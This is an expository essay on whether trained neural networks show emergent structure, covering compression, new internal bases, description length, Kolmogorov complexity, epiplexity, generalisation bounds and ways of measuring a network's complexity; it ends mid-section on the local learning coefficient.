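# Compression and new internal bases as evidence of emergent structure in trained neural networks

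## What does it mean to call structure in a trained network emergent?

In complexity science, a system of many interacting parts shows emergence when it comes to allow a new, shorter description that leaves out most of what the parts are doing and still predicts how the whole will behave. Physicists apply the idea to fluids and magnets, and biologists apply it to flocks and ant colonies. Since about 2022, machine learning researchers have used the word more loosely for neural networks, mostly to mean an ability that appears suddenly or that nobody programmed in. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025; published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell object to this looser use. They would call a network emergent only if it has reorganised internally in a way that makes a coarser description of it possible. Two of the signs they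 propose looking for are compression and new internal bases.

### Networks, training and interventions

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple units arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) points out that a stack of purely linear layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is its activation. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed after training.

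A network's weights start as random numbers, and a procedure called backpropagation, rather than a person, then adjusts them to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The training loss measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* notes that this loss falls along a regular curve as models, datasets and the amount of computation used in training grow, although the particular abilities of the resulting models remain hard to predict.

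A low training loss doesn't show how a network achieves it. For example, a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 999 might memorise the training pairs, storing a separate answer for each one it has seen out of a million possible pairs. Or it might learn something equivalent to the hundred single-digit sums and the rule for carrying. Both networks would give the same answers on the training pairs, but only the second would generalise, meaning that it would also correctly add pairs kept out of training.

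A pattern in a network's activations may be present without contributing to the output. To test whether it contributes, researchers change or delete part of the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, give a clear example using Pythia, a family of small language models with copies saved throughout training. For a task such as continuing a repeated sequence, they found the first saved copy that solved it and the copy just before. They then tested the models' attention heads, which determine how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions. They ran the earlier copy while forcing one head at a time to use the later copy's attention pattern, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Forcing the top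 heads together, up to sixteen of them, recovered most of the missing ability. In the repetition task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to copy, and the model needed both.

### From molecules to fluids

Krakauer and colleagues illustrate their own standard with a fluid. A litre of water holds about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and a molecular description needs the position and momentum of each. Fluid dynamics replaces these with a few bulk quantities, such as density, pressure and velocity, for each small region. This is an example of coarse-graining, which means describing a system with fewer variables, so that many detailed states count as one. An effective theory is a set of rules that predicts how coarse variables change without reference to the underlying details. The equations of flow are an effective theory because they calculate the bulk quantities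 at the next moment from their present values.

The effective theory works because the coarse variables screen off the molecules. Once the coarse variables are known, the fine details add nothing to the prediction. If *x* is the full microscopic state and *c* is the coarse state computed from it, the condition is

P(*c* at the next moment | *c* now, *x* now) = P(*c* at the next moment | *c* now).

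The physicist McKenzie (2025) calls the same condition informational closure in *Emergence*, a survey of the concept across the sciences, and gives fluid dynamics as an example. He also describes a causal version, in which someone can control the system at the coarse level without knowing anything about the level below. For example, changing the code that runs on a computer reliably changes what the hardware does, regardless of what the individual electrons do. McKenzie reports that Rosas and colleagues showed the two versions are equivalent. The causal version is more useful for neural networks because an intervention can test it directly.

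Outside physics, screening off is usually a matter of degree. Unemployment and interest rates predict recessions, though imperfectly, without anyone tracking individual workers. Krakauer and colleagues still count this as an effective theory.

Two cautions also apply to networks. First, liquids with very different chemistry obey the same equations of flow, so a coarse theory can work without revealing much about what lies beneath it. McKenzie warns physicists about the reverse inference: a microscopic model can reproduce the large-scale data and still have the wrong parts and forces in it. Similarly, a simple rule may predict a network's answers while the network computes them another way. Second, screening off is too easy to achieve unless we specify what the coarse variables should predict. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that lumping every microscopic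 state into a single one satisfies some of the formal conditions for a coarse-graining, but the result is useless because it perfectly predicts only itself. A coarse description of a network has to predict something that varies and that people care about, which in practice means the network's output.

### Five conditions and a minimum

The least that any claim of emergence needs, according to Krakauer and colleagues, is a coarse-graining together with a compressed description of the system that remains predictive. They call this necessary and stop short of calling it sufficient. They do not require an abrupt change. The word typically applies, they add, when at least some of five conditions hold:

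1. Scaling: adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation, which allows a more economical description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation lends itself to a new description.
3. Compression: the system contains compressed representations and exploits them to gain fidelity or efficiency.
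4. Novel bases: the system acquires new elements, an internal "alphabet", in which it encodes regularities.
5. Generalisation: abilities that arose from one task can solve different tasks.

On this list, scaling and criticality concern how an organisation comes about, compression and novel bases concern what it looks like inside, and generalisation concerns what it is good for. The fluid example does not fully meet the compression condition, because the physicist, not the water, does the coarse-graining and benefits from the shorter description. A network that meets the condition must itself run on the coarse variables, and Krakauer and colleagues say that the strongest evidence of emergence through compression is a system that operates directly on them. Showing that a network uses a short description is therefore what matters for trained networks, and it is much harder than showing that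 a short description of the network exists.

In mathematics, a basis is a set of directions whose combinations express every vector in a space. Krakauer and colleagues value a new basis because its elements can be combined and interpreted, which they say simple data compression does not offer. For example, nobody can read a zip file or build a new document by recombining its bytes. They value manifolds (curves, surfaces or higher-dimensional shapes on which activations lie inside a larger space) for a similar reason, because a smooth shape lets a system interpolate between known points and extrapolate to new ones.

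They apply the list fairly strictly. They are not persuaded by double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow, because ordinary linear and polynomial regression can show the same pattern. They find a change in the weight spectra of vision networks more persuasive. They remain undecided about a network that appeared to have built an internal representation of the Othello board.

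Good performance cannot settle whether a network's structure is emergent. One reason is that, as in the addition example, a network could get the same score by using either a table or a rule. The problem is worse for large language models, because outsiders rarely know the training data and so cannot tell whether a test question resembles something the model has memorised. Krakauer and colleagues also observe that a program may work only when its last piece is in place, so its performance can leap at the final step even though nothing has emerged. Their positive examples, too, rely on more than behaviour. Their case for emergence in a flock rests on both the local rules that each bird follows (separation, alignment, cohesion) and the collective motion that those rules produce.

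### Jumps in benchmark scores

The looser use of "emergent" comes mainly from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition became the standard example. Krakauer and colleagues cite figures in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. By their count, most of the roughly one hundred papers surveyed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) use the word in this sense, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines it that way.

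The standard objection, from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo in 2023, is that the jump may come from the metric used to score the model. Suppose a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*⁴. As *p* rises in equal steps from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, the score rises from about 1% to 13% to 66%. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, reports that Schaeffer produced the same apparent jump in a vision model, where nobody had claimed one, by using an equally strict metric. Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, having found that on six of their tasks cross-entropy improved steadily in small models while the main score stayed near chance. They considered the explanation incomplete because scores also jump on some multiple-choice tasks, where partial credit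 is not the issue.

The debate has since moved from model size to training. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten random starting points at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The repetition ability arrived abruptly and at unpredictable moments, earlier on average in larger models, and in some small models it never arrived. In a simpler artificial task, where the right attention pattern was known in advance, the cross-entropy loss itself stayed flat and then dropped, which a harsh metric cannot explain. Each drop matched the learning of one row of the underlying rule. Together with the transplanted attention patterns, this result ties a jump to a specific internal change, the kind of evidence that Krakauer and colleagues found missing. For the language models, the evidence still falls short of the minimum Krakauer and colleagues set, because Baherwani and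 colleagues moved whole attention patterns from one copy to another and did not replace them with a shorter rule that predicts the output.

For the complexity scientists, a sudden jump in ability is the wrong test of emergence. McKenzie shows why with examples from physics. When water boils, its density changes discontinuously, yet liquid and gas differ only in degree, and a suitable path through temperature and pressure turns one into the other with no discontinuity. Glasses and some magnetic materials, by contrast, acquire new properties through a smooth crossover. Berti and colleagues ask whether an ability that appears to improve smoothly under a finer metric should still count as emergent. By Krakauer and colleagues' standard it can, if the network has the right internal organisation, and a sudden ability may not count. Some of the machine-learning literature is moving toward a similar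 view. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, advises checking for internal measures of progress that change before the visible jump, and calls a capability "mechanistically emergent" only if its mechanism differs in kind from the one in small models.

### Is nonlinear training enough?

Havlík also rejects the jump definition. He argues that every unit in a network is simple and well understood, but that the whole is nonlinear and extremely sensitive to small changes. He cites a finding that changing one starting weight by 10⁻¹⁰ can have as much effect as redrawing all the weights at random. In his view, no analysis can derive the network's abilities from the behaviour of its units, or the reverse, and the only way to learn what a network will be able to do is to train it and see. The philosopher Mark Bedau called systems of this sort weakly emergent,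 and Havlík concludes that the abilities of deep networks are emergent whether or not they appear in a jump. CSET similarly considers every ability that a network acquires emergent, because people design only the architecture and the training procedure.

This works well against Wei and colleagues. Havlík notes that if engineers had only ever built large models, there would be no small ones to compare them with, and the definition could not be applied to abilities that plainly exist. He is also right that the steepness of a graph is a poor basis for a concept. But his own criterion is too broad. The network that stores its sums as a table came out of the same nonlinear training as the network that carries digits, and its final weights are just as impossible to derive in advance, so both would be emergent. Havlík does discuss grokking, a network's late change from memorising its training set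 to solving unseen cases, and interprets it as a passage from memory to understanding, but his criterion does not distinguish between the two.

Havlík disagrees with Krakauer and colleagues about what the word "emergence" is for. Havlík uses it where the whole cannot be deduced from its parts, while Krakauer and colleagues require that a short description of the whole succeed. A network that is intractable at every level can easily meet Havlík's criterion and fail theirs. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic who found that even simple responses of a language model seemed to need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" to describe faithfully. That finding counts against emergence by their criterion but not by Havlík's.

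### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Krakauer and colleagues raise a harder problem for their own position. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody aimed for that property. They call systems like this, in which simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour, knowledge-out. Organisms, brains, economies and language models are knowledge-in systems, which draw large amounts of structure from a complex environment and adjust their parts one by one to fit it. Engineered things are closer to this second group, and they all screen off detail because they would not work otherwise. A pocket calculator contains compact, efficient procedures for arithmetic, but hardly anyone calls them emergent, because engineers put them there. Training also pushes a network towards a target, so if the network ends up with a compact mechanism,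 it may be enough to say that it learned the mechanism, without calling it emergent.

McKenzie draws a related distinction between a crystal, whose atoms form a regular pattern by themselves, and an optical lattice, where a physicist uses lasers to hold atoms in the same kind of pattern. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) is stricter, reserving the word "emergence" for global order that grows spontaneously from local interaction. It contrasts this with attention, which relies on global coordination. That definition would exclude most current language models because they use attention, regardless of what structure they learn.

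Krakauer and colleagues accept that some knowledge-in systems show emergence. Their table of examples, all products of evolution or learning, includes flocking and the associative memory of Hopfield's 1982 network. For a knowledge-in system, they require a description of both the coarse global property and the local mechanism from which it arises. They also describe a limiting case without emergence, in which a system has enough capacity and data to match every detail of its environment with a detail of its own, and "no coarse-grained internal model is produced or required".

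This criterion can separate networks that hold a compact mechanism from networks that match their data piece by piece, without deciding how the mechanism originated. It can't separate emergent structure from merely learned structure, because all trained networks are learned. The paper is inconsistent about whether learned properties can be emergent. At one point it says that a property "programmed" by extensive training would hardly count as emergent, but elsewhere it accepts learned examples.

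There is a better reply to the calculator example than the one Krakauer and colleagues give. An engineer writes the calculator's procedure into it, but a training target specifies only outputs. A stored table of sums and the carrying rule can both produce those outputs exactly, so if a network has learned the rule, the target alone doesn't explain why. This reply has limits, because designers choose architectures and training penalties that may favour simple solutions, and text written by people already contains many rules worked out in full. Krakauer and colleagues concede the point about text when they say that claims of emergence weaken as language turns out to carry more information about the world.

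Experiments can partly separate what the task contributes from what would have happened anyway. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained a small layer on top of a fixed random network to predict chaotic motion. They varied the random network's settings and measured how independent of those settings the trained layer's encoding of the motion had become, on a scale where 1 means no detectable trace of them. The score rose from 0.78 to 0.96. When they scrambled the training target to remove its temporal order, the score still rose to about 0.85, so some of the compression did not depend on the task's structure.

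### Two claims to test

With the question of origins set aside, each sign becomes a claim that an experiment could refute.

The compression claim is that a rule can predict a network's output on inputs outside its training data from a few coarse variables computable from its activations, and that the remaining detail in the activations does not improve the prediction. The claim also requires that setting the variables by intervention changes the output as the rule predicts. The rule and the procedure for computing the variables must together be shorter than the description they replace, or the complexity has only moved into the procedure. Comparing these lengths requires specifying a code for writing the descriptions, because the ideal measure, Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object), is uncomputable.

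To say that a network has formed a new internal basis is to claim that training gave it a small set of directions, or a low-dimensional manifold, that it lacked at random initialization. Positions along these directions or on the manifold must track regularities in the data. The network must also produce the right output when familiar elements are combined in unfamiliar ways, and moving an activation along one direction must change the output as that direction's supposed meaning implies. If a network trained on scrambled targets has the same directions, they are not evidence that the original network learned the task's structure.

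The alternative to both claims is mere fitting, where a network matches the training data without using a shorter, reusable rule. Memorisation is the extreme case, with one stored answer per example. Less extreme cases are harder to detect. For example, a network could add numbers using thousands of partial shortcuts, each correct for a small family of sums, and do well on unseen pairs that fall into those families.

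## How can the length of a description separate structure from noise?

A learned rule and a stored list of answers have descriptions of different lengths, and the difference is easy to count in a small arithmetic task. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained networks on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 112 + 1 gives 0. Each of the two inputs has 113 possible values, so the full table has 113² = 12,769 sums. Specifying one of 113 answers takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so listing every answer takes about 87,000 bits. The networks saw 20% of the table in training, and listing those answers takes about 17,400 bits.

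A program for the rule is much shorter. One 58-character line of Python code prints all 12,769 answers. At eight bits per character, the line takes up 464 bits.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object and then stops. K depends on the programming language, but its values in any two languages differ by at most a constant that is the same for every object. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (Bédard and Bergeron, 2022) gives the standard reason, which is that a program written in one language will run in another if it comes with an interpreter of fixed length. The constant hardly matters for very large objects, but it could easily exceed 464 bits, so the small figures in this example are only illustrative.

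If the table's 12,769 answers are instead drawn at random, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of answers will print it, because there are too few short programs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the counting argument. Each program prints one object, and no more than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs have *n* − *c* bits or fewer, provided that no program is the beginning of another. So at most one in 2ᶜ of 2ⁿ equally likely objects has a program that short. The chance that a random table has a program at least 20 bits shorter than its list is therefore at most about one in a million.

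No program can compute K for every object. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would then be a description of the string far less than a million bits long, which is a contradiction. Finzi and colleagues also cite a theorem Chaitin proved in 1974, which says that every formal system of mathematics has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. So a mathematician can prove that nearly all random tables need about 87,000 bits, but cannot prove that this particular one does.

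Upper bounds on K are easy to get. As DeMoss and colleagues note, a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that outputs the original, so their combined length can't be less than K. Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers*, add that no general method can tell how far a given compressor's result is above K. The gap can be large, as it is for multiplication modulo 113. The program for the multiplication table is the addition program with one symbol changed. But when the table is listed row by row, no pair of neighbouring entries occurs twice, apart from the zeros at the start, so software that compresses by finding repeated runs would leave it near 87,000 bits.

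### Two-part codes

A two-part code describes data by first stating a model and then stating whatever the model leaves open. If L(H) is the number of bits needed to state model H, and P(x | H) is the probability that H assigns to the data x, the total length is

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H).

The minimum description length principle picks the model that makes this total smallest. A more complicated model is worthwhile only if it saves more bits in the second part than it adds to the first.

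The training answers take 17,400 bits to list. A model that treats all 113 possible answers as equally likely takes almost no bits to state but leaves all 17,400 to the second part. A lookup table leaves nothing to the second part but takes 17,400 bits to state, so memorising the data compresses nothing, as DeMoss and colleagues point out. The addition rule takes 464 bits to state and also leaves nothing to the second part, so its total is about 17,000 bits shorter than either of the others. With 68 or fewer training answers, however, the list is shorter than the program for the rule, and the principle selects the list even though the rule is true.

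Real data usually contain both structure and noise. If one entry in twenty of the full addition table is replaced with a random wrong answer, a good two-part code states the rule and then lists the 638 exceptions. Their positions take about 3,650 bits and their values about 4,350, so the whole code needs roughly 8,500 bits instead of 87,000. The rule is the structure, and the 8,000 bits of exceptions are the noise. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) applied the same method to a printed pattern of black and white bars with stray dots. As he added noise, the list of exceptions grew until describing the bars and the exceptions was no shorter than listing all 900 dots.

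### Noise has the highest complexity

Total complexity is nonetheless a poor measure of structure. A 128-bit line of Python prints a table in which every entry is 0, 464 bits suffice for the addition table, and a table of random entries needs about 87,000 bits. K is therefore nearly 200 times as large for the random table as for the addition table, although knowing some of the random table's entries doesn't help predict the rest. Ranking the tables by how far they compress has the opposite fault, because it puts the all-zero table first.

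Kolmogorov's remedy was to look at the model part of the code separately. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), a survey, traces the idea to his work of 1974. A model in this setting is a set S of possible tables that includes the actual one. The fewer tables S contains, the more closely it pins down the actual table; the shorter its description, the simpler the model. The Kolmogorov structure function gives the best fit available for each allowance α of model complexity:

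h(α) = the smallest log₂ |S| among sets S that contain the table and have K(S) ≤ α.

Here |S| is the number of tables in S, and log₂ |S| is the number of bits needed to pick the actual table out of them. With a very small allowance, the best available model is the set of all tables, and h is about 87,000. With a large enough allowance, S can contain only the actual table, and h is 0. In between, adding one bit to the model can always reduce h by one bit, because the added bit can record part of the table's position in the set. The graph therefore falls by at least one bit for each bit of allowance, and a steeper fall means that the model has captured a regularity.

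For the corrupted addition table, h drops from about 87,000 to 8,000 once α reaches roughly 500 bits, which is enough to state "the addition table with 638 wrong entries". Beyond that point, making the model longer only adds a description of noise. Sophistication, which Koppel introduced in 1988, is the smallest α at which the model and the remainder together are about as short as the shortest program that outputs the data. It is about 500 bits for the corrupted table and close to zero for a random table, since no model of a random table improves on the set of all tables.

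Bédard and Bergeron use this graph to define emergence. They call data emergent if the graph has several steep drops, each marking a model that captures more of the regularities than the one before. If the 638 wrong entries in the corrupted table were all exactly one too large, a slightly longer model could include this rule, and the remainder would drop again, from 8,000 bits to about 3,650. The table would then count as emergent, which suggests that the definition is too broad. A systematic misprint is a second regularity, but it doesn't provide coarse variables that make the fine details unnecessary.

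### Structure for an observer with limited time

Another weakness of sophistication is that it places no limit on how long a program may run. Suppose a cryptographic generator fills the table from a secret 128-bit key. The generator and the key together form a short program, so K is small. But anyone without the key would need an infeasible amount of computation to tell the table from a random one, let alone predict its entries.

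Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, that takes the time limit into account. They consider every program P that can both draw samples from a probability distribution and calculate the probability of any given outcome, each within T steps. For a random source of data X, they choose the program that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X).

This is a two-part code with a limit on running time. The length of the program that gives the shortest total description is the epiplexity of X, written S_T(X). The second term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), the part that remains unpredictable to an observer with T steps. A random table has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure generators exist, their output looks nearly the same as a random table to any observer whose running time is polynomial in the length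 of the data.

Searching through all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the programs and estimate how much information training put into them. The simpler estimate comes from the loss curve. It assumes a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each new piece of data using the network's current predictions, and both then train on that piece, so their networks stay identical. The total message length is the area under the loss curve. Subtracting the length of the same data encoded with the final network leaves the area between the curve and its final level, which is the estimate of the information in the model.

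On a random table that the network sees only once, the loss never falls below 6.82 bits per entry, so the estimate is zero. On the constant table, the loss falls sharply after a few entries, so the estimate is small. On the addition table, the estimate can far exceed the length of the rule, because it depends on how efficiently the network learns as well as on the data. If a network needed 2,000 entries before its loss suddenly fell to zero, the estimate would be about 13,600 bits, although the rule fits into 464. The estimate is also only a heuristic, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, because it is the difference between two upper bounds, and such a difference need not be a bound on anything.

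A more rigorous estimate, described in *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), uses two networks, a teacher that trains on the real data and a student that trains on samples from the teacher. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate samples from a random seed that sender and receiver share. The sender picks one by a rule that makes the choice equivalent to a draw from the teacher, and transmits only its number. The receiver regenerates that sample and trains an identical student on it, without needing the teacher. The length of each message is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from student to teacher, a measure in bits of how far their predictions differ. Adding up these lengths over training gives the length of a real code for the student. When the teacher has learned nothing that the student lacks, the message length is close to zero, however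 random the data.

Finzi and colleagues found that the loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger than the teacher–student estimate, but that the two usually rank datasets similarly. The rankings also separate structure from noise as intended. Qiu and colleagues measured little learnable structure in random or trivially repeating strings, more in images and most in text. Finzi and colleagues attributed over 99% of the information in an image dataset to randomness, such as the exact values of pixels.

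Finzi and colleagues' clearest test used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Rule 15 was easy to predict and had low entropy and low epiplexity. Rule 30 had maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 had moderate entropy and high epiplexity, and its loss kept falling as training continued. Only 256 such rules exist, so eight bits identify any of them. The three generating programs are therefore almost equally short, and Kolmogorov complexity would barely distinguish them.

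### Gliders and the short rule

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. This rule produces stable blocks, blinking patterns and gliders, which are groups of five live cells that travel diagonally across the grid.

An observer with unlimited computation does not need the concept of a glider, because it can apply the rule repeatedly to get the exact state at any later time. An observer without enough time for that can still predict fairly well by recognising the objects on the grid and knowing how fast they move and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues use this contrast to define emergence, comparing two observers, one with much more time than the other. The programs they need to predict a single step must differ in length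 by at most a constant. To predict many steps at once, the observer with less time must need a longer program, and the difference in length must grow without limit as the grid grows. Finzi and colleagues expect the Game of Life to meet this definition but have not proved it.

Finzi and colleagues looked for the same effect in rule 54 with two kinds of transformer, the type of network used in current language models. One predicted the final state directly, while the other wrote out intermediate states and so could apply the rule repeatedly. As the computing budget grew, the best direct predictor learned more and more structure. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step version gave the shorter total description, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. They conclude that the direct predictor had been learning about gliders and their collisions. The code lengths fit that explanation, but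 they don't show whether the network represents gliders.

The example complicates the idea that emergence permits a *shorter* description. The rule of the Game of Life takes a sentence, while a catalogue of its objects and their collisions is much longer. The catalogue saves computation, and often data as well. Carroll and Parola, in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024), define emergence by the saving in data: a coarse theory, such as fluid dynamics, predicts accurately from much less data than the microscopic description contains. Anyone who claims that a network has found a shorter description therefore needs to specify whether the saving is in the rule, in the variables it tracks or in the total two-part code under a fixed time limit. The glider catalogue lengthens the rule, but it shortens the total for an observer with little time to compute, because better predictions leave fewer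 errors to encode.

### Is emergence relative to the observer?

If gliders matter only to observers who can't run the full simulation, emergence may seem to be a property of the observer rather than of the system. Finzi and colleagues accept that the information they measure depends on the observer, since the same data can look random on a small computing budget and structured on a large one. Abrahão and Zenil reach a related conclusion about a different sense of emergence, in which a system's behaviour contains information that an observer's theory cannot supply. They prove that this kind of emergence depends on the observer's theory, but not on the programming language or measurement errors. They also prove that in some systems this information grows so fast that it eventually exceeds what any theory can supply.

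On the opposing view, which Dennett holds, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every dot, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with different senses or interests might see patterns that people miss. Bédard and Bergeron's drops likewise depend only on the data, apart from a small effect of the programming language. In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) bases the objectivity of emergence on computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can find a system's future faster than by following each step. This is closer to Havlík's view of neural networks than to Krakauer and colleagues', because it places emergence in systems that can't be predicted by a shortcut, whereas gliders provide one.

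The two answers conflict less than they appear to. The best description depends on the time limit, but once the limit is fixed, it does not depend on anyone's opinion. Dennett's patterns similarly exist for any observer but are useful only to one who can detect them. For a neural network, the limit is not arbitrary, because a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation on an input of a given size. An analyst with a much longer time limit might find a short rule that the network has no time to apply. The analyst might also overlook coarse objects that the network needs, because the analyst can do without them.

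### What a short description promises about new cases

Compression also matters for generalisation, through a bound that DeMoss and colleagues take from Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test risk ≤ training risk + √( (K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Risk is the expected share of wrong answers, n is the number of training examples, and K is the complexity of the trained model. The logarithms are natural, so K in bits has to be multiplied by log 2 ≈ 0.69 in the leading term. Lotfi and colleagues write this factor explicitly.

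For a single rule chosen before anyone sees the data, the chance that the training risk understates the true risk by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But if we search through many rules afterwards, one of them may fit by luck. The proof therefore divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, among all possible rules, giving a rule of complexity K the share 2^(−K). These shares add up to no more than 1. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound, apart from the 2 log K term, which accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where a description ends.

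For the modulo-113 task, n is 2,554. With δ = 0.01, the 464-bit rule, which makes no training errors, has a guaranteed error of at most about 26% over the whole table. Its true error is zero, so the bound is loose, but it rules out guessing. For a 17,400-bit lookup table, the bound is about 150%, which guarantees nothing. A network that makes no training errors would have to compress to about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, before the bound fell below the error rate of random guessing. None of DeMoss and colleagues' networks compressed that far.

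The bound remains valid, though looser, if K is replaced with the size of a compressed file. It also doesn't assume that the world is simple. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains that the weighting in favour of short descriptions need not match the process that generated the data or the preferences of the training method, and that a poor match only loosens the bound. However, the code must be fixed in advance. Otherwise, someone could train a network and then design a code that describes it in one bit, even if the network had only memorised its training data.

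The bound also requires independent training examples and test cases from the same source. Words in a text are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as the examples and obtained the first informative bounds for large language models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that those bounds covered only heavily compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text, and it extends informative bounds to models with up to 70 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues have since obtained tighter bounds for billion-parameter models, which improve as the models get larger if the training data grow in proportion. Their guarantee formally covers only the student network, not the teacher.

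Even a tight bound limits only average error, so a model can satisfy it and still reproduce passages from its training data word for word. A long description also doesn't show that a model will fail on new cases, since a better compressor might shorten it. If the description is of the function rather than the weights, K depends only on the model's outputs, so a small K doesn't determine how the network computes them.

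## How is the description length of a trained network measured?

The obvious way to bound a trained network's description length is to compress the file of its weights and count the bits. DeMoss and colleagues tried this on their modulo-113 networks with bzip2, an ordinary compression program. The compressed size barely changed during training, even though many of the networks went from guessing to perfect scores.

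However, the file is mostly noise. The main weight matrices of the network for addition hold about 197,000 weights, or 6.3 million bits at the usual 32 bits per weight. Because the starting weights are random and training uses randomly chosen batches of examples, most of the later digits in each weight stay random. If a weight is 0.0834172, the network may work just as well with 0.08, but bzip2 has to preserve every digit. No general method can pick out the random digits, because no program can decide whether information is random. Measuring a network's description length therefore requires some other criterion for what to discard.

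### Coarse-graining the weights

DeMoss and colleagues throw away a detail if the network can do without it. They accept simplified weights θ̂ in place of the trained weights θ if

|L(θ̂) − L(θ)| < ε,

where L is the loss on the training data and ε is a tolerance that they choose. JPEG compression works on the same principle, removing detail that the eye hardly notices. How far the weights themselves move is irrelevant. A large change to a weight that barely affects the outputs is acceptable, while a tiny change to a sensitive weight may not be. Since many weight settings count as one, this is a coarse-graining. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette had earlier measured the complexity of two simulated liquids mixing by blurring the picture and then compressing it, but they had to choose the amount of blur arbitrarily. A network's loss supplies a reason for the choice, although someone still has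 to set ε.

The procedure has two settings, τ and Δ. A search program proposes many pairs of values, and for each pair the procedure does the following:

1. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each built from one column and one row of numbers, and keeps the strongest pieces until they make up a fraction τ of the total strength. (This is a low-rank approximation.) A matrix of 128 rows and 512 columns has 65,536 entries, but ten pieces need only about 6,400 numbers. Beyond 102 pieces there is no saving, and the matrix stays whole.
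2. It rounds every remaining number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
3. It runs the simplified network on the training data and rejects the pair if the loss has changed by ε or more.
4. If the pair passes, bzip2 compresses the rounded numbers.

The estimated description length is the size of the smallest file found. DeMoss and colleagues report compression 30 to 40 times better than with naive methods. Both kinds of simplification matter, since rounding alone gave files about twice as large and, on two of the four tasks, did not show changes during training that the full procedure revealed.

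Even so, a 40-fold reduction of 6.3 million bits leaves nearly 160,000 bits, while listing the training answers for addition takes only 17,400. The file sizes can therefore suggest that one network is simpler than another, but they don't show that any of these networks has compressed its data.

The test also treats memorised answers as signal. Deleting one raises the training loss, so the procedure keeps it, just as it keeps a rule. Memorisation can be detected only from the length of the result. The procedure simplifies weights, so a small file doesn't identify any coarse variables in the activations, which an effective theory of the network would need.

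### The volume of equally good weights

A large file may mean that the network is complex or only that the compressor is weak. The local learning coefficient, written λ, is a measure of complexity whose definition involves no compressor. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings produce the same function. Take all the weight settings near a trained network whose loss is within ε of the minimum there, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero,

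V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which has a smaller effect than λ.

For example, if a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε of the minimum fill a circle of area πε, and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, its graph is a valley. The second weight can take any value, so the good settings fill a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is ½. Dividing ε by 100 divides the circle's area by 100 but the strip's area by only 10. If the loss is w₁²w₂², its graph has two valleys that cross. λ is still ½, but m is 2 because the crossing adds some area.

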